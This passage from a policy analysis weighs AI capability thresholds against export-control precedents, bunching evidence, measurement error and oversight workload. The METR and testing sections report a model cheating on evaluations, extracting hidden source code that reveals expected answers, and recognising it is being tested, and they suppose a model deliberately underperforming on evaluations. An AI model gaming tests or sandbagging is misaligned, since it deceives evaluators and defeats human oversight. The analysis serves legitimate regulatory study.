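| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | performance of 1,600 |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 4,700 | – | performance of 4,800 |

All four chips fall just outside the notification requirement. Notification was supposed to be a light burden, but CSET points out that nobody outside the government knew what standard officials would apply in the 25-day review. Since a notification could end in a refusal, chip designers had almost as much reason to stay below the lower edge of the notification band as below the main limit, and Nvidia built its chips just below that lower edge instead.

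The second rule still achieved much more than the first. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's performance, whereas the H800 had all of it. But the rule did not measure how quickly a chip moves data to and from its memory. The H20 does this faster than the H100, which makes it well suited to running trained models. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* counts both the H800, on sale for nearly seven months, and the H20 among DeepSeek's main chips. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, and a few months later it agreed to grant licences.

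#### The 2026 rules

In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. It lets officials consider licences case by case for chips with a performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. If a chip reaches either number, officials presume refusal. The 2023 rule did not cover memory.

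The new limits are generous, but the rule makes it very difficult to design a chip to fit them:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the department published the rule.
- The exporter has to explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment.
- The total performance that a company ships to China in a given model cannot exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American customers in the same model.

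The last condition would stop a special Chinese version even without the others, because half of zero is zero.

The rule names the MI325X, from Nvidia's main American competitor, AMD, as an example of an eligible chip. By AMD's published speeds, its performance is about 20,900, just below the limit of 21,000. But AMD had built the chip before the limit existed, and the regulators set the limit just above it. A product just below a limit is evidence of bunching only if the limit came first.

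Companies can also respond to a limit by changing where a chip is or who owns it. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that in November the department moved to curb Chinese companies' use of rented chips in data centres abroad and extended licence requirements to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

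Under that rule, a data centre needs a licence if it gives companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo access to a total performance above 12 million, or roughly 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The department counts linked data centres together so that nobody can stay under the limit by splitting up the chips. Since 2022 it has likewise counted several chips on one circuit board as a single chip, adding up their performance.

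An AI law would need a similar principle. A company could connect a dozen narrow models with a program that passes each task to the right one, and the combined system might be general even though no single model is. If the law rated all the parts that work together as one system, the company would gain nothing by dividing a general system into narrow ones.

### Missiles with a range of 290 kilometres

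Seven industrial countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 as an informal understanding on limiting exports of missiles and drones. It now has 35 members. Its strictest category is an "and" rule, under which members agree to a strong presumption against exporting any system that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. These thresholds roughly match the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and the distances that matter in a small theatre of war. A second category covers systems that can fly 300 km or more with less than 500 kg, and governments decide on these case by case.

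Russia's Iskander-E, the export version of a ballistic missile, has a range of 280 km and carries 480 kg, which puts it 7% below the range limit and 4% below the payload limit. The Russian army's version flies up to about 500 km. The Chinese CX-1, a cruise missile that appeared at an air show in 2014, also has a maximum range of 280 km, although China is not a member of the regime.

BrahMos, a cruise missile from an Indian–Russian company, had an official range of 290 km for many years, which kept it under the second category's 300 km cutoff. India joined the regime in 2016 and tested a version with a range of about 450 km the following year. Ship and land versions now reach 800 to 900 km, while the export version still has a range of 290 km. The missile's warhead weighs only 200 to 300 kg, so the strictest category would probably not have covered it at any of these ranges.

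The sequence suggests that the limit, not the engineering, had determined the original range. It also shows how quickly a manufacturer can use performance it has held back. But the shorter range did restrict customers while it lasted, because a 290 km missile cannot hit a target 450 km away. By contrast, a customer with enough H800s could do much of what the 2022 chip rule was meant to prevent.

Missile designers can trade payload against range, because the same rocket flies further with a lighter warhead. A missile that carries 700 kg for 290 km falls just short of the 300 km range limit, but with a 500 kg warhead it would probably exceed it. The regime therefore asks governments to consider whether any version of the missile could carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever its advertised payload.

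The regime also defines range as the greatest distance a missile can fly by design with full tanks, regardless of operating restrictions or the reach of its data links, so a seller cannot bring a long-range missile under the limit by promising to fire it only at nearby targets. A law on AI could likewise define autonomy as the most a system can do without supervision, regardless of any restrictions its operator has switched on.

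### Bunching among cars and firms

The chip and missile cases involve only a few products each, and the explanations rely partly on guesses about what designers intended. Economists have measured bunching at thresholds using data on thousands of cars or firms. They fit a smooth curve to the data away from the threshold, extend it across the threshold, and compare it with the actual numbers. A surplus on one side and a shortage on the other show how many products or firms have moved across.

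Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018) studied Japanese fuel-economy rules in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*. The rules sort cars into weight classes and set easier targets for heavier classes, so a carmaker whose model is slightly below the next class can make compliance easier by adding weight. Ito and Sallee found many more cars just above the class boundaries than a smooth distribution of weights would predict. They estimated that the rules had increased the weight of about 10% of Japanese cars, by an average of about 110 kg. The added weight tends to increase fuel use, which the rules were meant to reduce, and makes the cars more dangerous to others in a crash.

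Later Japanese subsidies created thresholds in both weight and fuel economy, so a carmaker could qualify by making a car more efficient, heavier or both. An AI developer faces the same choice under a rule that covers several properties, and changes whichever one is cheapest to change, even if the legislators cared about another.

American fuel-economy targets follow a smooth curve based on a car's footprint, the area between its wheels. The curve has no class boundary where cars can cluster, but every carmaker gains a little from making its cars slightly larger. This matches what the model predicts for graded scores, and it is harder to detect because it leaves no gap or cluster in the data.

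In France, many labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, including requirements for a works council and profit-sharing. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that firms cluster just below 50 employees and that their number drops sharply above it. They estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP in their main case and 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. The loss comes partly from productive firms that stay small. The equivalent for AI would be useful systems that developers keep below a cutoff only because of the rule.

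The bunching of firms just below 50 employees is more pronounced in tax data, where firms report their own size, than in payroll records. Some firms therefore probably employ 50 or more people but report fewer. AI developers would also report most of the facts about their own products, so bunching in their reports could mean either that they had changed their systems or that they had changed only the paperwork.

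### Is there bunching at AI compute thresholds?

The nearest existing equivalent in AI is the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, above which developers of general-purpose models have additional duties. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of such thresholds, collects estimates that put Claude 2 (3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and Llama 3 70B (6.3 × 10²⁴) below the threshold, and GPT-4 (2.2 × 10²⁵) and Gemini 1.5 (5.0 × 10²⁵) above it. None is very close to it. Some of the models came out before the EU settled on the threshold, so their developers could not have been aiming to stay below it.

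After Llama 3 70B, Meta released a model in July 2024 for which it reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is weak evidence against bunching, since Meta could have stayed below the cutoff but did not.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. But it does not test whether developers avoid thresholds, because it extrapolates growth in computation without observing how developers behave near a threshold.

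A proper test would need hundreds of models and reliable figures on the computation they used, and neither exists yet. *Data-Centric AI Governance* notes that most leading developers do not publish those figures. The notch model also predicts little bunching when duties are light compared with the value of a better AI model, as the existing duties are. The lack of visible bunching at 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore weak evidence about what would happen at 10²⁷ FLOP if Aguirre's prohibition became law.

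Efficiency gains are a reason to expect more bunching over time. *Data-Centric AI Governance* describes training methods and model designs that achieve similar results with less computation. As these improve, developers give up less performance by staying under a fixed limit. Regulators could lower the limit to compensate, as Aguirre proposes, but they would have to keep pace with developers, and the chip case suggests that they may be a year behind.

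### Would a notification band help?

Aguirre's limits on computation already include something like a notification band. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Three of those four, including Aguirre's, prohibit training above one threshold and require a licence or monitoring above a lower one. In all three, the higher threshold is 100 times the lower. Aguirre's thresholds are 10²⁷ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The fourth proposal, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, prohibits training above 10²⁵ FLOP and has no lower threshold.

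A band that wide is hard to escape. A developer who stops at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP avoids the prohibition but would have to cut computation by a factor of about 90 to leave the band. By contrast, the upper and lower performance limits of the main band in the 2023 chip rule differ by only a factor of two.

A band could also cover the three properties. Developers might have to notify an authority of any system rated at least 0.5 on all three, with the ban still beginning at 0.7. The company from the model, which lowered autonomy from 0.9 to just under 0.7 for $16 million, would have to notify. To avoid notifying, it would have to lower autonomy below 0.5, which would cost $64 million. It would almost certainly notify instead, provided that notifying costs little and doesn't usually lead to a refusal. Q, the system with perfect generality and intelligence and an autonomy of 0.6, would also be in the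 band. N, the specialist in breaking into computer networks, would fall outside it because its generality is only 0.2.

If notifying costs $2 million, the model predicts that a small group of companies that would have preferred an autonomy of up to about 0.57 will build just under 0.5 instead. This distortion is much smaller than the ban's. The H20 illustrates the problem when officials can turn a notification into a refusal and nobody knows how often they will. An authority that wants developers to report honestly should therefore say in advance when a notification could lead to a prohibition.

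### Can a developer leave autonomy out and add it back?

Intelligence and generality come mainly from training, which is expensive to repeat, whereas autonomy depends mostly on the software around a model. Autonomy is therefore the easiest of the three properties to leave out and to restore.

In the model, the company lost $16 million because its agent became less useful to customers. If a customer can restore the missing autonomy for $1 million, they will pay only about $1 million less for the agent. The company then has a reason to build below the cutoff to avoid even a small burden. The system in use would be as autonomous and as dangerous as it would be without the law, but official figures would include one fewer system above the cutoff.

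The clauses that count what a system "can easily be modified to exhibit" are meant to stop designers from building just below the cutoff. Under such a clause, the company has to remove autonomy so thoroughly that adding it back is no longer easy, so it loses close to the full $16 million. The clause is useful mainly because it makes the cheapest way to avoid the ban more expensive.

The chip rule of 2022 had a clause of this kind, and it seems to have worked as written. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden transfer rate, and Nvidia's spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. But the clause could not solve the larger problem that chips with the lower rate were still good enough. A modification clause stops people from restoring a missing property, but it doesn't help if the system is dangerous without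 that property.

A modification clause also creates its own cutoff, because it depends on how easily a system could be made autonomous, and a developer could aim for a product that is just hard enough to modify. *How to Catch a GPU* lists a proposal by Scher and colleagues that would prohibit more than 10²³ FLOP of additional training. That is a clear limit on retraining, but connecting a model to a browser and letting it work in a loop requires no additional training. A limit for autonomy would have to be set in hours of skilled work or in money, and regulators would have to test it by trying to make the system autonomous.

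If regulators read the clause strictly, autonomy would hardly affect what the rule bans. If Aguirre is right to doubt that very capable general systems can be kept passive, every such model with public weights would count as autonomous, and the triple-intersection ban would become a ban on highly general and highly intelligent systems, including the oracle.

This would make bunching less attractive. In the example, the cheapest way to avoid the ban would be to lower generality, which would cost $48 million instead of $16 million. Lowering generality is also harder to reverse if the developer has to train the model for a narrow purpose, as Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems requires. A filter that makes a general model refuse all questions outside one subject would not qualify. But society would lose general tools, and keeping them is much of the reason for banning only the combination.

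On a more moderate reading, the oracle would count as passive only while its developer keeps the weights private. The developer can then decide which tools the model may use, limit how many steps it takes without human involvement, and watch for customers who run it as an agent.

The chip rule of January 2026 suggests another test. It gives lenient treatment only to products that American customers already buy, so a chip built to fit the limit does not qualify. Similarly, an AI authority could refuse passive status to any model that the same developer also runs as an agent. The authority would not have to judge how easily the model can be turned into an agent, because the developer has already done it. Many of the leading models would probably lose passive status immediately, because their developers sell them both as chat assistants and as agents.

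No modification clause covers what a developer could do with its next version. The makers of BrahMos kept the missile's range at 290 km while that suited them, and a longer-range version was ready to test a year after India joined the regime. A company that stays just under an AI ban could likewise keep the research and software for a fully autonomous system and use them once a government repeals or suspends the law. With a notification band, the authorities would at least know which companies are in that position.

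## How much does measurement error matter under each design?

The examples so far have assumed that a regulator knows every rating exactly, including the 0.7 given to P, the invented agent that barely counts as strong on all three properties. In 2026, tests of AI systems are much less precise. A small error changes a developer's duties slightly under a graded score, but under a cutoff it can decide whether the developer has any duties at all.

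### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs the best-known test of how long a task an AI agent can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff give each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long a skilled person needs for each one. They then fit a curve:

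chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can manage, not how long the model works by itself. A regulator could use h as a rough guide to autonomy, but h also reflects intelligence.

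In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different results, depending on how the evaluators scored its attempts to cheat. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
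|---|---|---|
| as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| as successes | over 270 hours | – |

If a law set the threshold for strong autonomy at 40 hours, a working week, Sol would fall well below it on METR's usual method and well above it if the evaluators left out the cheating. The usual method also gives a model a lower score the more it cheats, so a lower score is not good evidence that the model is safer.

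METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

The intervals are wide even without a dispute over cheating. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026, the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warned that its tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, the range from 5 to 40 hours in Sol's first row covers a year of progress.

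In March, METR (2026) reviewed the method and attributed most of the uncertainty to the choice of tasks. There are only about 230, and none would take a person more than 30 hours. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7. The human times are also uncertain, since the time for about one in five individual attempts is off by more than a factor of three. In January, when METR (2026) changed the set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed.

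The March review also found that a model's 50% horizon can fall when it does better on easy tasks. When the reviewer changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the estimated success rate on long tasks. Under a legal limit of 10 hours, a developer could therefore bring a model into compliance by making it more reliable on short tasks.

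Even a precisely measured horizon could be a poor predictor of performance on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that take four to eight hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of less than about three hours, far below the lowest of Sol's three estimates. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's.

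METR has started to address this gap. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

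### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to measuring generality. A model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. The test also compares how many actions the model needs with how many ordinary people needed.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The model's effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before acting, also matters,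 but mostly with the Standard harness.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both headline scores may be accurate, because they describe two different systems built from the same model. A law would have to specify which one counts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had argued over an earlier model that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, while ARC Prize defended a uniform setup as the fair way to compare companies. For a ban, the better choice is probably the strongest setup that anyone can readily build, because a customer could end up using it.

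Comparing scores from the two setups is also misleading. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet made this comparison too, and gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

### Three tests that can each go wrong

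Suppose each rating comes from a test whose errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard error of 0.05. About two thirds of results then fall within 0.05 of the true value. A system's true rating is 0.75 on all three properties, one standard error above the threshold of 0.7.

Each test gives a result of at least 0.7 about 84% of the time. An "and" rule requires all three results to reach 0.7, so if the errors are independent, it covers the system only 0.84³, or about 60%, of the time. In an average, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The standard error of the average is 0.05/√3, or about 0.029, which puts the system 1.73 standard errors above a cutoff of 0.7, so the cutoff covers it about 96% of the time.

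| True ratings (A, G, I) | "And" rule covers it | Cutoff on the average covers it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 60% | 96% |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.75, 0.95, 0.95 | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 0.45, 0.90, 0.90 | almost never | 96% |

The "and" rule depends on the lowest of the three results, which tends to fall below the lowest true rating when the results are noisy. For the system in the top row, the lowest result averages about 0.71, although every true rating is 0.75. The problem is much smaller for the system rated (0.75, 0.95, 0.95), because only its autonomy is close enough to the threshold for an error to matter.

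The "and" rule does better in the last row, which could describe an assistant that is very general and capable but whose users approve most of its steps. Its autonomy is five standard errors below the threshold, so the "and" rule practically never covers it by mistake. A cutoff on the average covers it as often as it covers the system in the top row, since both average 0.75. Better tests would make this worse, because with half the standard error the cutoff on the average would cover the assistant practically every time. If Aguirre is right that people keep control of a system that lacks one property, the average restricts the assistant for no good reason.

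Errors change a developer's bill less under a graded burden with no cutoff. In the earlier cost model, a developer paid either $30 million for scoring above the cutoff or $4 million for each tenth of a point. If the graded charge applied to all three properties, errors of this size would typically change the bill by about $3.5 million. Under the "and" rule, the developer of the top-row system would have a 60% chance of paying $30 million and would otherwise pay nothing.

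Count-based tiers also reduce the consequences of measurement errors. They would put the top-row system in RT-3 about 60% of the time and in RT-2 about 34% of the time. In RT-2, its developer would still have to register it and get an assessment approved.

On the other hand, a cutoff tolerates very large errors in systems that are far from it. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, its interval for the 50% horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes. METR could still call the model a low-risk improvement because even 350 minutes did not worry it. Under a smooth burden, measurement error would make every developer's burden slightly wrong, even for systems far from dangerous, and give each developer a reason to contest it.

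### When the errors move together

The 60% and 96% figures depend on errors in the three tests being independent. If the same error affected all three tests equally, averaging would not reduce it, and both rules would cover the top-row system 84% of the time.

| Correlation between errors | "And" rule | Cutoff on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 89% |
| 1 | 84% | 84% |

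Errors on the three tests are likely to be somewhat correlated, because the same people often run all of them with the same software. A harness that discards a model's reasoning could lower its results on autonomy, generality and intelligence together. Errors in the estimates of human working times could also affect all three tests if they all relied on those estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, finds that a consistent error as large as the usual differences between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to the pace of progress than to whether a particular model has passed a cutoff.

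Correlated errors narrow the gap between the rules, but a consistent bias in one direction harms both. If each test underrates the top-row system by 0.05, the results cluster around 0.70, so the "and" rule covers it 12.5% of the time and the average covers it 50% of the time. Repeating the tests would not help, since more runs would only bring the results closer to the wrong value.

For METR's horizons, even the direction of the bias is unclear. Most alternative calculations in its March review lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but ErnestScribbler raises horizons by 28% to 47% by accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks.

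### What a safety margin costs

A regulator can allow for measurement error by restricting systems whose measured ratings fall somewhat below the threshold. Caputo and colleagues recommended such buffers for risk tiers. The size of the buffer depends on how often the regulator is willing to miss a system like P, whose true ratings are exactly 0.7.

To cover P 95% of the time, an "and" rule would have to treat a measured rating of about 0.59 as strong. A cutoff on the average would have to be about 0.65, a margin less than half as large. Both margins would also restrict systems that are truly below the threshold. If a system's true rating is 0.65 on every property, the "and" rule would apply to it about 66% of the time with the margin, compared with 0.4% without it. The cutoff on the average would apply about 47% of the time, up from 4%.

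If systems were spread evenly over all possible ratings, the lower cutoff would increase the share of systems the "and" rule covers from 2.7% to about 6.7%. Some of the added systems might deserve to be covered. The rule would cover Q, the system with perfect generality and intelligence and an autonomy of 0.6, about 55% of the time instead of 2%. A legislator who thinks Q is harmless will see this as a drawback, while one who thinks Q is more dangerous than P will welcome it.

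METR's intervals for time horizons often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so a cautious regulator might halve a 40-hour threshold to 20 hours. If horizons double every four months, this would restrict the leading developers about four months earlier. That difference is modest if the original threshold is roughly right, but the gap between benchmarks and real work suggests that a benchmark threshold could already be far too strict, and halving it would make it stricter still.

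### Disputes over weights

Someone has to decide how much each property counts toward the score. The assistant rated 0.45 on autonomy and 0.9 on the other two properties averages 0.75 when the weights are equal. If autonomy counts for half and the others for a quarter each, its average falls to 0.675, and the chance that a cutoff at 0.7 covers it drops from 96% to about 21%. A company that sells assistants therefore has good reason to lobby for a heavy weight on autonomy, and no test result can show that weight is wrong.

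An "and" rule has no weights, although companies can still dispute each threshold. With a score, they can also dispute how the scale is spaced, because the ranking depends on it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a score that adds one point for every tenfold increase would treat them as equal.

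### Developers who want a low result

Companies now advertise high scores. OpenAI, for instance, says Astra effectively matches people on ARC-AGI-3. A ban or a graded burden would give companies a reason to prefer low scores, and they would have many ways to get them that look legitimate. For example, changing Astra's effort setting from max to low reduces its score on the Standard harness from 62.7% to 17.5%. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats, and cheating lowers a model's measured time horizon under METR's usual method.

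Developers could also benefit from choosing between test runs. Suppose the developer of the system rated 0.75 on every property runs all three tests three times and submits only the most favourable round. It would have a 79% chance of escaping the "and" rule, because one low result in any round is enough. With a cutoff on the average, its chance would be about 12%. A smooth burden has no cutoff, but each hundredth of a point off the score would still reduce the developer's burden slightly. Under either design, the regulator should require developers to report every run, or have its own testers run the tests.

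Outside testers currently depend on the companies they test, whose policies determine how much access they get. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on Sol before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warns that the public shouldn't treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR published a study in November 2026 of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary.

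The model might also distort the results. METR observed that Sol often seemed to recognise that it was being tested and reasoned about the test environment. If a future model deliberately did badly on evaluations, all three of its ratings could be too low, so neither the "and" rule nor the average would be reliable.

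## How would the work of oversight grow under each design?

Repeated test runs, safety margins and independent testers all require staff. An authority has to classify each system by determining which rules apply to it, review the systems that the rules cover, and check again when a developer changes something. A ban on the triple intersection reduces the work of classification. Its effect on the rest of the work depends on how common strong systems are and on what counts as one system.

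### A thousand systems

Suppose an authority has to classify 1,000 systems. Each property is strong in any given system with probability p, independently of the other two, and one test shows whether one property is strong. Under the "and" rule, the authority can stop testing a system at its first weak result. Every system takes one test, a share p takes a second, and a share p² takes a third, so the average number of tests per system is

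1 + p + p²

Count-based tiers and graded scores always need all three tests, because the last result can still change the total.

| p | Tests, "and" rule | Tests, tiers or score | RT-0 | RT-1 | RT-2 | RT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,240 | 3,000 | 512 | 384 | 96 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1,750 | 3,000 | 125 | 375 | 375 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 2,440 | 3,000 | 8 | 96 | 384 | 512 |

The "and" rule saves a smaller share of tests as AI systems improve. At p = 0.2, it saves more than half the tests and catches 8 systems, while 488 systems are in RT-1 or above. At p = 0.8, it saves less than a fifth of the tests and catches 512 systems, while 992 are in RT-1 or above.

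The value of p depends on which systems the authority looks at. Among all products that contain AI, including spam filters and film recommendations, p is probably still low. Among the largest language models, generality is close to certain and expert-level intelligence is common, so the authority would learn much only from the autonomy test.

To include the staff time spent on reviews, suppose a test takes 5 staff-days and a review takes 10 in RT-1, 40 in RT-2 and 100 in RT-3. These figures are invented. Each staff member works 220 days a year, and the "and" rule requires a review only for systems with all three properties.

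| Staff-days | "And" rule, p = 0.2 | Tiers, p = 0.2 | "And" rule, p = 0.8 | Tiers, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 6,200 | 15,000 | 12,200 | 15,000 |
| Reviews | 800 | 8,480 | 51,200 | 67,520 |
| Total | 7,000 | 23,480 | 63,400 | 82,520 |
| Staff needed for a year | 32 | 107 | 288 | 375 |

The tiers need more than three times as many staff as the "and" rule at p = 0.2, but only 30% more at p = 0.8. At p = 0.8, reviews account for most of the work under both designs, and most of the reviews are in RT-3, which both designs cover. A flat ban would take less work than this version of the "and" rule, because the authority would only have to establish that a system falls under the ban. But a developer who stands to lose the whole value of a product will probably contest that finding, and the authority would also have to look for undeclared systems.

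Treating the properties as independent is a simplification, and it understates the work the "and" rule requires if Aguirre is right that they tend to rise together. In the extreme case, where all three are always strong or weak together, p = 0.2 gives 200 systems with all three and 800 with none. The "and" rule then needs 1,400 tests and catches 200 systems instead of 8, so its total rises from 7,000 to 27,000 staff-days. The tiers would need 35,000. Developers who keep their products just under a cutoff would have the opposite effect.

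The order of the tests matters too. If autonomy is strong in 20% of systems, intelligence in 50% and generality in 80%, testing in that order takes 1.3 tests per system, and the reverse order takes 2.2. When the tests also differ in cost, the authority should start with the one that has the lowest value of

cost / (1 − p)

which is the cost of the test divided by the chance that it settles the matter. A one-day check of generality that 80% of systems pass comes out at 5, and a ten-day autonomy test that 20% pass comes out at 12.5. The generality check should come first, although it rarely rules anything out.

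A pass-or-fail test can also be less thorough than a rating. It takes no laboratory testing to tell that a spam filter is weak on autonomy, but a scoring system would still have to give it a number. The example assumes that every test takes the same amount of work, so it probably understates how much classification work the "and" rule saves.

### Models, products and deployments

The example assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as one system. Since autonomy depends mostly on the software around a model, the same model can be a passive assistant in one product and an agent in another, and a customer can change the settings of either product.

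Suppose ten developers each offer three models. Each model goes into four products, and fifty business customers set up each product in their own way.

| Unit | Cases | Three tests for each case | Generality and intelligence tested once per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30 | 90 | 90 |
| Product | 120 | 360 | 180 |
| Deployment | 6,000 | 18,000 | 6,060 |

Testing generality and intelligence only once per model halves the work at product level and cuts it by two thirds at deployment level. The "and" rule can reduce the work further. If only ten of the thirty models are strong on both generality and intelligence, the authority can skip autonomy tests for everything built on the other twenty. That leaves at most 100 tests at product level and 2,060 at deployment level.

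Even so, 2,060 is more than twenty times the number of tests for the models alone. The extra testing is an administrative argument for clauses that count what a system "can easily be modified to exhibit". If a model's autonomy is the most that someone could easily give it, the authority can test autonomy once per model and doesn't have to test the deployments. The drawback is that a carefully supervised deployment gets the same rating as a reckless one of the same model.

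Counts of AI models usually leave these differences out. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 model and R1, the reasoning model made by training V3 further, count as one. That makes sense for a rule about computation, but under a rule about intelligence they would be two cases, because the further training was meant to make R1 better at reasoning. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* similarly warns that its figures may be too low, because the rules could also apply to companies that modify a model, for example by adding software around it.

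### Checking again after a change

Developers update their products often, and each update can change a rating. Under the "and" rule, the authority only has to confirm that a system's weak property is still weak. Under a score, it has to recheck all three ratings, because any of them may have changed.

At p = 0.2, 992 of the 1,000 systems are outside the triple intersection. If developers update each system four times a year, the "and" rule needs about 3,970 repeat tests a year, plus a few more when a weak property turns out to have become strong. A score needs 12,000. Under either design, repeat testing soon takes more work than the original classification. The authority could reduce the 12,000 by retesting only what an update affects, such as autonomy when the developer adds a tool, but it would then have to trust or check the developer's account of the change.

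Someone also has to decide when a change is large enough to count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a new public report for each "substantially modified" version of a large model, and the largest developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. That saves the state a great deal of work, but it lets the companies influence how often they have to report. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, in the text on AGORA, goes further by defining a developer to include anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above 10²⁶ operations, so a company that only adapts such a model could have to join the federal evaluation programme.

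### What current laws ask, and of whom

No law in force yet requires anyone to classify AI systems by the three properties. The European Union and three American states regulate the most advanced models based mainly on computation and revenue, which takes less work.

Under the AI Act, a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk" (European Commission, 2025). The Commission can also designate models using other criteria in the Act, including how many tasks a model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can reach. The EU therefore has something like a test of generality and autonomy, but it uses the test to designate individual models instead of applying it to all models.

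A wider group below that level has lighter duties. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a model is likely to count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A model trained only to play chess or transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took ten times as much computation. The rule combines a computation threshold with a rough test of generality. It applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

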